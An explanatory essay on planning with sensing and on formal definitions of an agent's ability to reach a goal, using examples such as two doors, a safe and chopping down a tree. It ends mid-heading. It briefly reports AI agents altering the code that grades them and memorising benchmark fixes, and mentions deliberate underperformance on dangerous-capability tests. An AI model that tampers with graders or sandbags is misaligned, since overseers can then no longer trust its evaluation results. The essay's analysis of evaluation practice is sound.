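# Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that depend on unpredictable sensing, and how to test it

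## Plans, sensing and what it takes to carry a plan out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and planning means choosing those actions in advance. Much early planning research assumed that the agent knows its exact starting situation and can predict exactly what each action will do. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the field, calls this the omniscience assumption. Under it, the agent has no need to observe anything as it acts, because it can work out every step beforehand. But robots, programs that search for information and most people at work learn some of what they need only after they have started, and what they learn determines what they should do next.

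*Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with two doors. An agent knows that a treasure lies behind one door and a monster behind the other, but not which is which. One plan is to go through door 1 if the treasure is there, and otherwise through door 2. The agent can prove before it moves that doing what the plan prescribes leads to the treasure, but it cannot follow the plan because it cannot tell whether the treasure is behind door 1.

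Other correct plans have the same defect. An agent that does not know which door leads to the treasure cannot follow the plan "Go through the door that leads to the treasure." The plan "Go through one door or the other, so as to end up at the treasure" does not tell the agent how to choose. If one of the doors has a window, the plan can begin with a look through it. One window is enough, since a monster behind door 1 means a treasure behind door 2. The rest of the original plan is unchanged, and the agent can now carry it out because it knows whether the condition is true by the time it reaches the "if".

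### The vocabulary of the example

The position of the treasure is a *hidden state*, a fact about the environment that the agent isn't told and can learn only by acting. *Partial observability* means that an agent cannot see every fact that bears on what it should do. Looking through the window is a *sensing action*, an action taken to find out a fact about the world. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) gives the example of a Mars rover that does not know which of the rocks around it contains an interesting mineral, but can drive up to a rock and switch on a detector. Theorists often treat sensing actions as a separate class that leaves the world unchanged. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) does so purely for ease of exposition. In practice, one action often both senses and changes the world. For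 example, turning a handle to find out whether a door is locked may also open the door.

The agent's *belief state* is the set of worlds that fit everything it has observed so far. (Some theories use probabilities over worlds instead.) Let w₁ be the world with the treasure behind door 1 and w₂ the world with the treasure behind door 2. The agent starts with the belief state {w₁, w₂}. When it looks through the window, it rules out the world that doesn't match what it sees, leaving {w₁} or {w₂}. One observation is not always enough to identify the world. Brafman and Shani also use a small grid in which monsters occupy unknown squares and give off a stench that reaches every neighbouring square. An agent that smells the stench learns that a monster is close but not where it is, so it may have to smell from several places to narrow its belief state to one world.

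A *contingent plan* is a plan in which the next action depends on what the agent senses. One can draw it as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each thing the agent might observe there. A fixed plan is a single sequence of actions that the agent carries out regardless of what it senses. No fixed plan is sure to reach the treasure, because "take door 1" fails in w₂ and "take door 2" fails in w₁.

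The first plan also branched, so a good plan needs more than branches. Lespérance and colleagues also require it to be *executable*, which means that it gives the agent enough information at every step to know what to do next. This is easy to check with the belief state, because at each step the plan must prescribe the same action in every world that the agent still considers possible. The original plan fails because it prescribes door 1 in w₁ and door 2 in w₂ before the agent can tell these worlds apart. The window plan first prescribes "look" in both worlds. After the look, only one world remains possible, so the plan prescribes only one action.

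A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent has seen and done to its next action, so the same restriction applies. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, an action's effects can depend on anything in the world, but the agent can choose its action based only on what it observes and remembers. "Door 1 in w₁, door 2 in w₂" is a well-defined function of the world, but an agent without a window could not follow it as a policy.

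*What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996) counts a plan with sensing as correct only if the robot knows at the outset that the plan will lead to the goal. *Ability*, in the sense relevant here, similarly requires one way of acting that the agent knows will reach the goal in every world it considers possible.

How detailed a plan must be depends on who will carry it out. Lespérance and colleagues imagine the instruction "look through the window, then pick a door and go through it, so as to end up at the treasure". An agent that can reason ahead will use what it saw to pick the right door. A simpler agent that chooses arbitrarily at every open point may pick the door with the monster behind it. The same instruction is therefore executable for the first agent but not for the second, so anyone assessing what an agent can do has to account for how much of the reasoning was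 already done in writing its instructions.

### Agents whose policy comes from training

In the two-door problem, the designer writes everything down, including the two things the window can reveal. Classical planning research uses larger problems, but their descriptions also list the facts that each action can uncover. Nobody can draw up such a list for a *learned agent*, an AI system whose policy comes from training. Today a learned agent is usually a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is the *scaffold*. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together.

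*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent partly by its capacity to adapt through tasks with "multiple steps and uncertain outcomes along the way". To list everything that such an agent may sense, a developer would have to include every web page, file and error message it might come across, many of which depend on what the agent did earlier. The number of possible histories also grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten yes-or-no observations in a row to more than a million for twenty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run for thousands of steps, with the output of each step feeding into the next.

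The agent's strategies are just as hard to list. Training stores the policy in a huge number of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a table of rules. Developers can watch the agent run, but they see only what it does in the situations they thought to set up. Testers can't list the strategies in advance either. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have altered the code that was grading them, in ways the test designers had not foreseen. Anthropic describes more benign cases, in which agents regularly find legitimate solutions that the test writers had not thought of.

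### What testers measure

This matters most where the task is hazardous. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system could do something that would allow serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, but that the tests fail to capture risks from new domains and novel tasks. Those are the cases where an agent would have to find things out for itself.

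A system can have an ability and not show it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Testers see only performance, which may fall short of competence because the model lacks a tool it needs, refuses the task, runs out of computing budget or deliberately does badly. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. The Singapore Consensus observes that however hard testers try, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

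The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt. In the two-door example, an agent that ignores the window and picks a door at random finds the treasure half the time, so its pass@1 over many such tasks is about 50%. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the same agent scores 99.9%, almost as high as an agent that looks through the window every time. Repeated attempts therefore let an agent succeed by luck where it would otherwise need to look. Outside the test, an agent that opens the monster's door may not get a second attempt.

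### Two ways to misjudge an agent

Asking for a plan is the simplest way to credit an agent with an ability it lacks. If asked how to get the treasure, an agent with no window can give a flawless answer about door 1 and door 2, and a tester who grades that answer will pass the agent. Language models are very good at producing such answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the correct procedure for a problem, even as working code, and then fails to carry it out.

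The agent at the doors fails because it lacks a fact, whereas a model in the knowing-doing gap may have every fact and still lose its place in the plan. A tester can detect neither failure from a written plan. An agent may also faithfully follow a declared plan that does not suit the environment, which *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes from straying off the plan.

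The same error arises when an agent repeats a solution it has already seen. If a published version of the puzzle put the treasure behind door 2, and a model saw that version in training, it could walk straight through door 2 and pass. Something very similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair problems taken from public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name that the problem statement did not mention. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and in its written reasoning it recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

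Memory is a legitimate resource that people use all the time at work, but it supports an ability only while the world matches what the agent remembers. If someone moves the treasure, an agent that relies on memory will walk into the monster, while an agent that looks will avoid it.

The opposite error is to deny an agent an ability it has. Suppose a test passes an agent only if it looks through the window, but the agent instead listens at the door, hears the monster breathing and takes the other door. The agent fails the test even though it sensed the hidden fact and reached the goal. Anthropic says test designers often have an instinct to check for particular steps in a particular order, and calls this approach "too rigid". Its example is a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged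 its solution better for the customer.

OpenAI found clearer cases in SWE-bench Verified. One task's tests import a function by a name that isn't in the problem statement, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 problems and found that 35.5% had tests that were too strict in this way. It had chosen problems that one of its models often failed, so the share in the full set is probably lower.

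To avoid the second error, testers should often drop the script and grade only the result, as Anthropic recommends. But a grader that accepts any route to the goal will also accept routes that avoid the task, such as looking up the answer online or tampering with the scoring. The airline loophole is a borderline case, because a customer would call it resourceful but the airline might not. A test can also make both errors. After leaving SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the benchmark has tests that reject valid work and tests that let incomplete work through, and withdraws the recommendation.

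In dangerous-capability evaluations, the errors also have different consequences. A developer may restrict a useful product for no reason if it wrongly concludes that a model has a hazardous ability, but if it wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability, it may release a model that can do serious harm and learn of the mistake when that harm occurs.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

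Can learned agents carry out tasks in which the right next step depends on facts that nobody can tell them in advance? How could a tester find out without making either error? Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has its own weakness.

Logic and planning theory can establish what any agent would need in order to succeed, including cases where reasoning can't make up for having no way to observe something. Such proofs don't show whether a particular language model has what it needs. Experiments in small artificial worlds, such as a grid of monsters, come closer because the experimenter knows the hidden fact, can change it between runs and can record whether the agent looked before it acted. However, these worlds are very different from an office or a laboratory. Experiments that change the surroundings of a familiar task without telling the agent are better at distinguishing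 memory from sensing, provided that the changed task still has a solution.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test the abilities that people worry about most, and they have all the elicitation and grading problems described above. Another source of evidence is the record of agents in real use, including tests that went wrong when an agent acted on systems its testers had not meant it to reach. Because nobody scripted these situations, they can reveal strategies that no designer would have thought to include. But without experimental controls, it is often hard to tell what the agent knew at each step, or whether it would succeed again if one hidden fact were different.

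## Logical definitions of knowing how to achieve a goal

Suppose a combination safe locks for good after one wrong attempt. Anyone who can turn the dial is physically able to dial the number that opens it, but a person who doesn't know the combination can open it only by luck. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, argued that designers of planning programs at the time overlooked this problem. They usually assumed that an agent can achieve a goal whenever it is physically able to perform an action that would achieve it.

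The person at the safe knows that some number opens it, but there is no particular number that the person knows opens it. Logicians express this difference by the order of two symbols. Let ∃x stand for "there is an x such that", and let Know(P) stand for "the agent knows that P":

- Know(∃x: dialling x opens the safe)
- ∃x: Know(dialling x opens the safe)

Anyone who understands safes satisfies the upper formula, but satisfying the lower one requires knowing the combination. The symbol ∃ is a *quantifier*, and much of the theory of ability depends on whether it comes before or after "Know".

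*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985), a technical report that includes the full theory, explains the difference with possible worlds. An agent's belief state is the set of worlds that fit what it knows, and the agent knows that P if P is true in all of them. Take a safe whose combination is three numbers from 0 to 99. Before the agent sees the combination, its belief state contains a million worlds. The upper formula is true because some combination opens the safe in each world. The lower formula is false because it requires a single combination that works in all million worlds, and the combination is different in each. If the agent reads the combination on a slip of paper, only the world with that combination remains in its belief state, and the lower formula becomes true as well.

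An agent can therefore have a correct description of the right action and still not know which action it is. "Dial the combination of the safe" is correct advice in all million worlds, but it means a different action in each. Similarly, in Moore's telephone example, John can't call Bill if he knows only that Bill has the same number as Mary. He needs what philosophers call a *rigid designator*, an expression like "321-1234" that refers to the same thing in every world.

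### From single actions to plans

Under Moore's definition, an agent can achieve a goal by a single action if it knows which action that is and knows that the goal would hold afterwards. This is too strict for longer plans, because the agent would have to know from the beginning exactly what it will do at every step. Someone about to read the slip of paper, for example, doesn't yet know what they will dial. Moore therefore also allows a plan if the agent knows what to do first and knows that doing it will leave it able to carry out the rest. The same test then applies to the rest of the plan, step by step until the end.

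In earlier work, Moore had to add a separate requirement that an agent following a branching plan know whether the plan's condition is true. In the 1985 theory, this follows from the general requirement that the agent know what to do. At the two doors, for example, an agent that can't tell where the treasure is doesn't know which action the branching plan describes.

Agents often have to infer the fact they need from something they can observe. Moore's example is litmus paper, which turns red in acid. To find out whether a solution is acidic, an agent has to see the colour of the paper, know that the test has just taken place, and know how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who later finds a red strip on the table sees the same colour but learns nothing about the solution. Similarly, a language model can use a tool's output to infer a hidden fact only if it has information about what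 produced the output and how the output depends on that fact.

Ernest Davis's *Knowledge preconditions for plans* (1994) defined what an agent must know to execute a plan, both for agents that reason as they go and for agents that don't. Lespérance and colleagues independently arrived at a very similar account. They point out that Davis does not discuss the ability to achieve a goal, as opposed to executing a given plan.

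In 1996, Levesque defined a small programming language for plans that contain yes-or-no sensing actions. A plan in this language can branch only on the result of the sensing action immediately before the branch. The language cannot express the plan for the windowless agent, because that plan would have no sensing result to branch on. Because of this restriction, an agent always knows how to execute a plan in the language, even if it can neither reason about the world nor remember what it sensed earlier. Fangzhen Lin and Levesque later proved that such plans are enough to achieve any goal that is effectively achievable.

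### OnPath, CanGet and Can

Lespérance and colleagues define ability in the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing a changing world, without referring to any written plan. A *situation* is a possible state of the world at some point in a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. An *action selection function*, written σ (sigma), assigns an action to every situation. It may assign different actions to two situations that the agent can't tell apart, so the agent may not be able to follow it.

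The definition of ability has three layers. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The expression s ≤ s′ means that s′ is s itself or a situation the agent can reach from s by possible actions.

**OnPath(σ, s, s′)** = s ≤ s′ ∧ ∀a ∀s″ [s < do(a, s″) ≤ s′ → σ(s″) = a]

In words, s′ lies on the path that starts at s and follows σ, because every action between s and s′ is the one σ prescribes. This layer does not involve the agent's knowledge.

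**CanGet(φ, σ, s)** = ∃s′ { OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Know(φ, s′) ∧ ∀s″ [s ≤ s″ < s′ → ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s″)] }

Here φ (phi) is the goal, and "now" stands for whatever situation the agent is in. The agent can reach the goal by following σ if the path leads to a situation where it knows that the goal holds, and if at every earlier step it knows which action σ prescribes. The quantifier ∃a stands before "Know", as in the lower formula for the safe, because knowing that σ prescribes some action isn't enough.

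**Can(φ, s)** = ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)

The agent can achieve the goal if there is one σ such that it knows in advance that following σ will get it there.

To apply this to the two doors, assume that the agent recognises the treasure when it reaches it, and that nobody who meets the monster gets a second try. These are the candidates for σ:

| What σ prescribes | Treasure behind door 1 | Treasure behind door 2 | Does the agent know each next action? |
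|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the treasure's door | Treasure | Treasure | No |
| Always go through door 1 | Treasure | Monster | Yes |
| Always go through door 2 | Monster | Treasure | Yes |
| Look through the window, then go through the treasure's door | Treasure | Treasure | Yes |

Without a window, only the top three rows are available. "Go through the treasure's door" fails the last condition in CanGet, because the agent doesn't know which door σ prescribes. If σ always prescribes the same door, the agent knows what to do but doesn't know that it will reach the treasure. So Can is false. With a window, the bottom row meets every condition, so Can is true.

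The windowless agent is in the same position as the person at the safe. "Always door 1" satisfies CanGet in one world and "always door 2" satisfies it in the other, so the agent knows that some σ would get it to the treasure, but it doesn't know which one. Definitions that build up ability step by step lead to the same conclusion here, but they fail for some plans of unknown length, such as chopping down a tree without knowing how many strokes it will take.

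Whether Can is true depends on the agent's whole belief state rather than on which world is real. If the treasure is behind door 1, an agent that always takes door 1 will reach it, but Can is still false, as it would be in the other world. A success in one world therefore can't establish ability in this sense. The tester also has to know what would have happened in the other worlds that the agent could not rule out.

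The definition is also very strict. An agent whose method works in all but one of the million worlds in its belief state does not count as able to achieve the goal under Can, because it doesn't *know* that the method will work. That standard is reasonable for a proof, but few people could meet it in their jobs. A score such as pass@1, which measures how often a single attempt succeeds, is often more useful.

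### How much a plan can leave out

An agent must be able to reason ahead to follow the instruction to look through the window and then pick a door "so as to end up at the treasure". Lespérance and colleagues make this precise by defining two kinds of executor. When the instructions leave a choice open, a *dumb* executor picks arbitrarily, while a *smart* executor looks ahead and picks an option that it knows will let it finish.

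Both definitions use the idea of executing a program under a strategy, where σ now settles the choices that the program leaves open. An agent can execute a program δ (delta) under σ if the program finishes and if, at every point, the agent knows either that it has finished or what to do next. Leaving out some technical detail, the definitions are:

- Dumb knowing how: for every σ that the agent knows how to follow, it can execute δ under σ.
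- Smart knowing how: there is a σ such that the agent knows that it can execute δ under σ.

Suppose the look shows that the treasure is behind door 2. A σ that picks door 1 leads to the monster, so the dumb executor does not know how to carry out the instruction. The words "so as to end up at the treasure" don't help it, because it reaches them only after it has gone through a door. The smart executor needs only one σ that works, and it knows that picking door 2 will work.

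The word "know" in the smart definition rules out cases where an agent finishes a program only by luck. For example, a program might check whether a light is on and wait forever if it is off. If the light is on, an agent will run the program to the end and know what to do at each step. But it couldn't have known beforehand that the program would end, so even a smart executor doesn't count as knowing how to execute it.

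Lespérance and colleagues take the idea to its limit with the program "until you know that the goal holds, do some action". They prove that an agent can achieve a goal if and only if it knows how, as a smart executor, to execute this program. A plan for a perfect reasoner can therefore leave out all advice about which actions to choose. Levesque's language is for executors at the other extreme, where the plan has to spell out every action and every branch because the executor would not work them out for itself.

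Language models fall somewhere in between, and nobody can say in advance exactly where. But without a window, even a smart executor has no σ that it knows will work, and the agent still doesn't know where the treasure is, however detailed its plan.

### One strategy for situations that look the same

A poker player's strategy has to prescribe the same move for every hand the opponent might hold, given what the player has seen, so it can't be "call if the opponent's hand is worse than mine". Game theorists call a strategy that meets this requirement *uniform*. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, notes that the knowledge condition in CanGet is much the same requirement.

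Uniform strategies are common in logics for reasoning about games, for example in the work of Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek (2004). Some of these logics have one operator for "the agent has a strategy that ensures φ" and another for "the agent knows that". Joining the two gives "the agent knows that it has a strategy that ensures φ". *Strategically Knowing How* (2017) cites Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes (2007) for the point that this fails as a definition of knowing how, even if all strategies have to be uniform.

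In the two-door example, "always door 1" and "always door 2" are both uniform, and one of them is sure to win, so the windowless agent knows that it has a winning uniform strategy but not which one it is. The definition in *Strategically Knowing How* therefore puts the quantifier first, requiring a single uniform strategy that the agent knows will ensure the goal. Researchers in planning and in game logic settled on nearly the same condition.

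Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007) argue in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* that a team of agents needs more than the existence of a working plan, because there may be several working plans that don't fit together. They describe two agents who act in turn and haven't agreed on any signals beforehand. The agent that acts first knows a hidden fact. The other doesn't know the fact, but it knows that its partner does, and it can see its partner's actions.

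Suppose the goal requires the informed agent to press a button if the fact is true and leave it alone if the fact is false, and requires its partner to do the opposite. The team can achieve this because the partner can watch the informed agent and do the opposite. If the goal is relaxed so that the informed agent may do anything, while the partner must still press the button exactly when the fact is false, the team can no longer achieve it, even though any pair of actions that met the strict goal also meets the relaxed one. The informed agent could press the button to mean "true" or to mean "false", and its partner cannot know which. Ghaderi and colleagues object that the operators Jamroga and van der Hoek introduced for such cases assume either that the team members can communicate or that a third party chooses the plan for them.

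### Knowing how when the ingredients are missing

In all these definitions, what an agent can do depends on its present situation. In ordinary speech, though, we can say that a cook with an empty pantry knows how to make a dish. The logician Yanjing Wang captures this sense in *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015). The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if at least one plan, started in any state where ψ holds, always ends in a state where φ holds. If ψ is "the ingredients are at hand", the formula can be true of the cook even when the pantry is empty.

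In the basic version of this logic, a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (Areces and Fervari, 2021) explains that the plan must lead from every ψ-state only to φ-states and satisfy *strong executability*, which means roughly that it can never get stuck partway. By this standard, even an agent with a window doesn't know how to reach the treasure, because no fixed sequence works in both worlds. Wang suggests extending the logic to plans with conditions and loops, and *Strategically Knowing How* replaces fixed sequences with strategies.

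Wang points out another odd result, which is that an agent counts as knowing how to achieve a goal whenever a good plan exists among the things it is able to do, even if it has no idea that the plan is good. This would be a serious flaw in an account of language-model agents. A model with access to a computer's command line can type any sequence of commands, so it would count as knowing how to do anything that some sequence of commands reliably achieves. Areces and Fervari address the problem by grouping plans that are equally good as far as the agent can tell. The agent knows how to achieve the goal only if there is a group in which every plan works.

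### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

These logicians all define knowing how in terms of facts about what a plan or strategy will do, and most require the agent to know those facts. Some philosophers reject this approach. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is a disposition to do it well, not knowledge of facts. He noted that people can be witty without being able to state any rules of wit. He also argued that the opposite view leads to a regress. If acting intelligently always required thinking of the right fact first, then thinking of that fact, which one can also do well or badly, would require thinking of another fact first, and so on without end.

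Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in "Knowing How" (2001). On their account, someone knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way that they know to be a way for them to ride one. This has the same quantifier order as Can: there is a way, and the agent knows that it works. Stanley and Williamson add that the person must think of this way practically, not just recognise it. A person who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle" may be right and still not know how to ride.

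Suppose an agent can describe a method perfectly but can't perform it. For Ryle, it knows how to describe the method, which is different from knowing how to carry it out. Stanley and Williamson could say either that the agent knows the relevant fact but not in the practical way, or that it knows how but is unable to perform, like a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt she can't do herself. Neither view lets a tester infer from a good description that the agent can carry out the method. The two views differ more sharply over an agent that performs well but can't explain how, which is common with learned agents, whose policies nobody can read as rules. Ryle can easily accept this case, whereas Stanley and Williamson have to say that the agent knows a fact it can't put into words.

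The computer scientist Munindar Singh observes that Moore and others studied the knowledge required to execute plans, not know-how itself. For example, in the technical report, Moore assumes that the agent already has a general procedure for dialling numbers and lacks only the number. Under Can, an agent that knows it should go through door 1 is similarly assumed to be able to do so. Dialling could be broken down into finger movements, but there would always be some actions that the agent simply performs. The know-how that interested Ryle is in those basic actions, and the logic presupposes it.

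This limits how well the definitions apply to language models. They can show that an agent lacks information it needs, but they don't cover a model that has all the information and then loses its place in a long procedure, because they assume that an agent can keep its place.

### Perfect reasoning and false beliefs

The possible-worlds account of knowledge also assumes that agents are perfect reasoners. If P is true in every world that fits what the agent knows, then the agent knows P, however hard P is to work out. Suppose the combination of a safe is the larger prime factor of a number printed on its door. If the number is 8,633, anyone with a little patience can work out that the combination is 97, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. If the number is a product of two primes with 300 digits each, the calculation may be infeasible, but the answer is still the same in every possible world. Under Moore's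 definition, any agent that can read the number would therefore count as able to open the safe.

Moore acknowledges the problem and compares the assumption of perfect reasoning to the "frictionless case" in physics. Moore suggests that in practice one should assume an agent draws a conclusion unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This is a fair defence when the definitions are used to show that a task is impossible without more information, because if even a perfect reasoner has no strategy that it knows will work, no real agent has one either. The definitions are much less useful for showing that a particular agent will manage a task, because a real agent may fail to find a strategy that a perfect reasoner would have.

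These definitions also assume that what the agent knows is true. Moore states this explicitly, since believing that an action will work doesn't make it work. But real agents act on beliefs, some of which are false. Klassen notes that Lespérance and colleagues don't seem to state that knowledge must be true, and that if it could be false, their agents could count as knowing how to do impossible things. If knowledge must be true, the logic can't represent an agent that wrongly thinks it knows how to achieve a goal.

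Klassen's solution is to define knowing how in terms of beliefs that the agent can revise. The agent ranks the worlds it considers possible by how plausible they are, and it believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. If an observation rules those out, it falls back on the next most plausible. With π standing for a policy, the definition has this form:

**KHow(φ)** = ∃π Bel(π achieves φ) ∧ ∀π [Bel(π achieves φ) → π achieves φ]

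Bel means "the agent believes that". For an agent to know how to achieve a goal, there must be a policy that it believes will achieve the goal, and every policy it believes will achieve the goal must actually do so. A policy achieves the goal only if it succeeds whatever the environment's rules allow the environment to do. The agent must also have a correct belief about the next action whenever it is its turn to act, and correctly believe at the end that the goal holds.

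The definition requires that every policy the agent trusts actually works, because it doesn't specify which one the agent will choose. For example, an agent may believe that a safe accepts either of two codes when one of them has expired. It is right about the other code, but it may still dial the expired one. The requirement may be too strong for an agent that has reliable habits for choosing between policies.

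Klassen proves that this definition agrees with Can if the agent's beliefs are accurate and nothing else acts on the world. The two definitions can differ when the agent's beliefs are wrong or change. An agent that knows how to do something always believes that it does, but an agent can also believe this falsely. In one of Klassen's examples, a restaurant customer wants lasagne and at first believes that they know how to get it, because they expect the waiter to bring whatever they order. Then the waiter greets them in a way that suggests incompetence. The customer now expects a random dish and stops believing that they know how to get lasagne, although they can still order exactly as before.

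This answers the objection about false beliefs, but not the one about perfect reasoning. Klassen's agents still believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, so they would have no trouble with the 600-digit number on the safe. In addition, their policies have to work only in the worlds they find most plausible. Klassen suggests that one might want a stricter version that also covers less plausible worlds.

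Klassen also raises the problem that an agent can get credit for a result it didn't cause. An agent that can predict the sunrise, and can tell when the sun has risen, counts as knowing how to achieve the goal of the sun being up. Other logicians avoid this by requiring that the agent made a choice that guaranteed the result and could have made one that didn't. A tester can apply the same idea by checking whether the goal would have been achieved if the agent had done nothing.

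## Plans whose number of steps cannot be bounded in advance

At the two doors, an agent with a window needs one look and one step through a door. Its plan is *bounded*, meaning that its maximum number of steps is known before it starts. Many ordinary plans are not bounded. Belle, in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* (2022), gives the example of clearing a table without knowing how many objects are on it. The agent picks up an object, puts it away, checks whether the table is clear, and repeats until it is.

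Theorists usually study such plans through a simpler example, which Lespérance and colleagues used to test their definition of ability. An agent wants to fell a tree. It knows that some finite number of chops will bring the tree down, but it doesn't know the number or any upper limit on it. After each chop it can look, which shows only whether the tree is up or down. The obvious plan is to keep chopping and looking until the tree is down.

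Each possible world can be labelled with the number of chops that the tree still needs, so the tree is down in world 0. A chop turns world 3 into world 2, and a look changes nothing. This is the full run for a tree that needs three chops:

| Action | Chops still needed | What the agent sees | Worlds it now considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Chop | 2 | | 0, 1, 2, … |
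| Look | 2 | Tree up | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Chop | 1 | | 0, 1, 2, … |
| Look | 1 | Tree up | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Chop | 0 | | 0, 1, 2, … |
| Look | 0 | Tree down | 0 |

The agent then stops, having taken six actions. A tree that needs n chops takes 2n actions. A fixed plan of three chops would also have felled this tree, but as Belle points out, it would fail on a tree that needs four.

The agent knows that some number of chops will fell the tree, but there is no specific number that it knows will fell it. The same difference in quantifier order kept the agent from opening the safe, because it had to know which combination to dial. The agent can still fell the tree, because it always knows its next action and never has to name the number of chops.

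The agent meets the definition of Can from the previous section, since a single strategy works in every world the agent considers possible. If the agent can't look, it doesn't meet the definition, because it would never know that the tree was down.

### Building up from the goal

Both verdicts seem right, but a natural definition of ability contradicts the first. It builds ability up one step at a time, as Moore did. An agent can achieve a goal if it already knows that the goal holds, or if there is some action that it knows will leave it able to achieve the goal.

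Lespérance and colleagues prove that Can fits this pattern exactly, at least when every action is always possible. But the pattern alone doesn't define Can, because other notions of ability fit it too. For instance, the claim that every agent can achieve every goal is consistent with both conditions. The usual remedy in logic is to take the *least fixed point*, which is the smallest set of situations that fits the pattern. An agent then counts as able only in situations where the two conditions require it.

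This works well in the two-door example. The set starts with the situations in which the agent has the treasure. The first step adds those from which one action is sure to lead into the set, which are the situations in which the agent knows the right door. Applying the same rule again adds more situations, including the agent's starting point, because the agent will know the right door after looking through the window.

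For the tree, the same construction starts with the situations in which the agent knows that the tree is down. It can add a situation only if one action there is sure to lead to one of these. Looking after a chop may show that the tree is down, but it may also show that the tree is still up. Chopping leaves the agent not knowing whether the tree is down. So the construction adds nothing, and the agent counts as able to fell the tree only when it knows that the tree has already fallen.

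Lespérance and colleagues also tried defining ability as being able to achieve the goal in at most k steps, for some number k. With a window, the treasure hunter meets this definition with k = 2, but the tree feller does not meet it for any k. These failures led them to Can, and they left open whether some other natural pattern has Can as its least fixed point.

Moore's axioms, and later ones by Leora Morgenstern, have the opposite problem of being too permissive. According to Lespérance and colleagues, they don't rule out that an agent knows how to carry out a program that repeats one action forever, although no agent can finish such a program.

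### Preparing for every consistent result

The same error appears in a form closer to working software. Many agent programs keep a *knowledge base*, a store of sentences about the world, and choose actions by reasoning from it. *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2004) examines what they call the "entailment and consistency" account of when such an agent knows how to run a program. A knowledge base *entails* a sentence if the sentence must be true given everything in it, and is *consistent* with a sentence if the sentence could be true given everything in it. On this account, the agent knows how to continue if its knowledge entails that the program has finished. Otherwise, its knowledge must entail which action comes next, and the agent must know how to continue after every sensing result consistent with its knowledge.

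The account implies that the agent doesn't know how to run the chop-and-look program, even though requiring it to be ready for anything it might see sounds prudent. Suppose the agent has chopped and looked ten times and the tree is still up. Seeing "up" at the eleventh look is consistent with what it knows, because the tree may need twelve chops or more. The same is true at every later look. The account therefore requires the agent to be ready for a run in which it chops forever and the tree never falls.

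Every finite part of the endless run fits some tree in the example, but the whole run fits none, because none of the trees survives an unlimited number of chops. Checking one look at a time can't detect this. Logicians would call it a failure of *compactness*, the property that a set of sentences is consistent whenever all its finite subsets are.

The proof in a longer version of the 2004 paper shows how the definition fails. The claim that the agent knows how to run the program at the start depends on the claim that it knows how to continue after one failed round, which depends on the same claim for two failed rounds, and so on. Like the least fixed point, the definition includes only the claims that its conditions require. Deleting this whole chain violates neither condition, because no claim in it rests on a finished program alone.

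Sardina and colleagues also prove that the limit shown by the tree example is general. Whenever the account implies that an agent knows how to run a program, a plan without loops can do the same job. Such a plan has finitely many branches, each of finite length, so its longest branch sets a maximum number of steps. The account therefore never implies that an agent knows how to carry out a task that needs an unbounded plan. De Giacomo, Lesperance and colleagues had already reported this limit in an earlier version of the work, *On Deliberation under Incomplete Information* (2003).

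### The boundedness theorem

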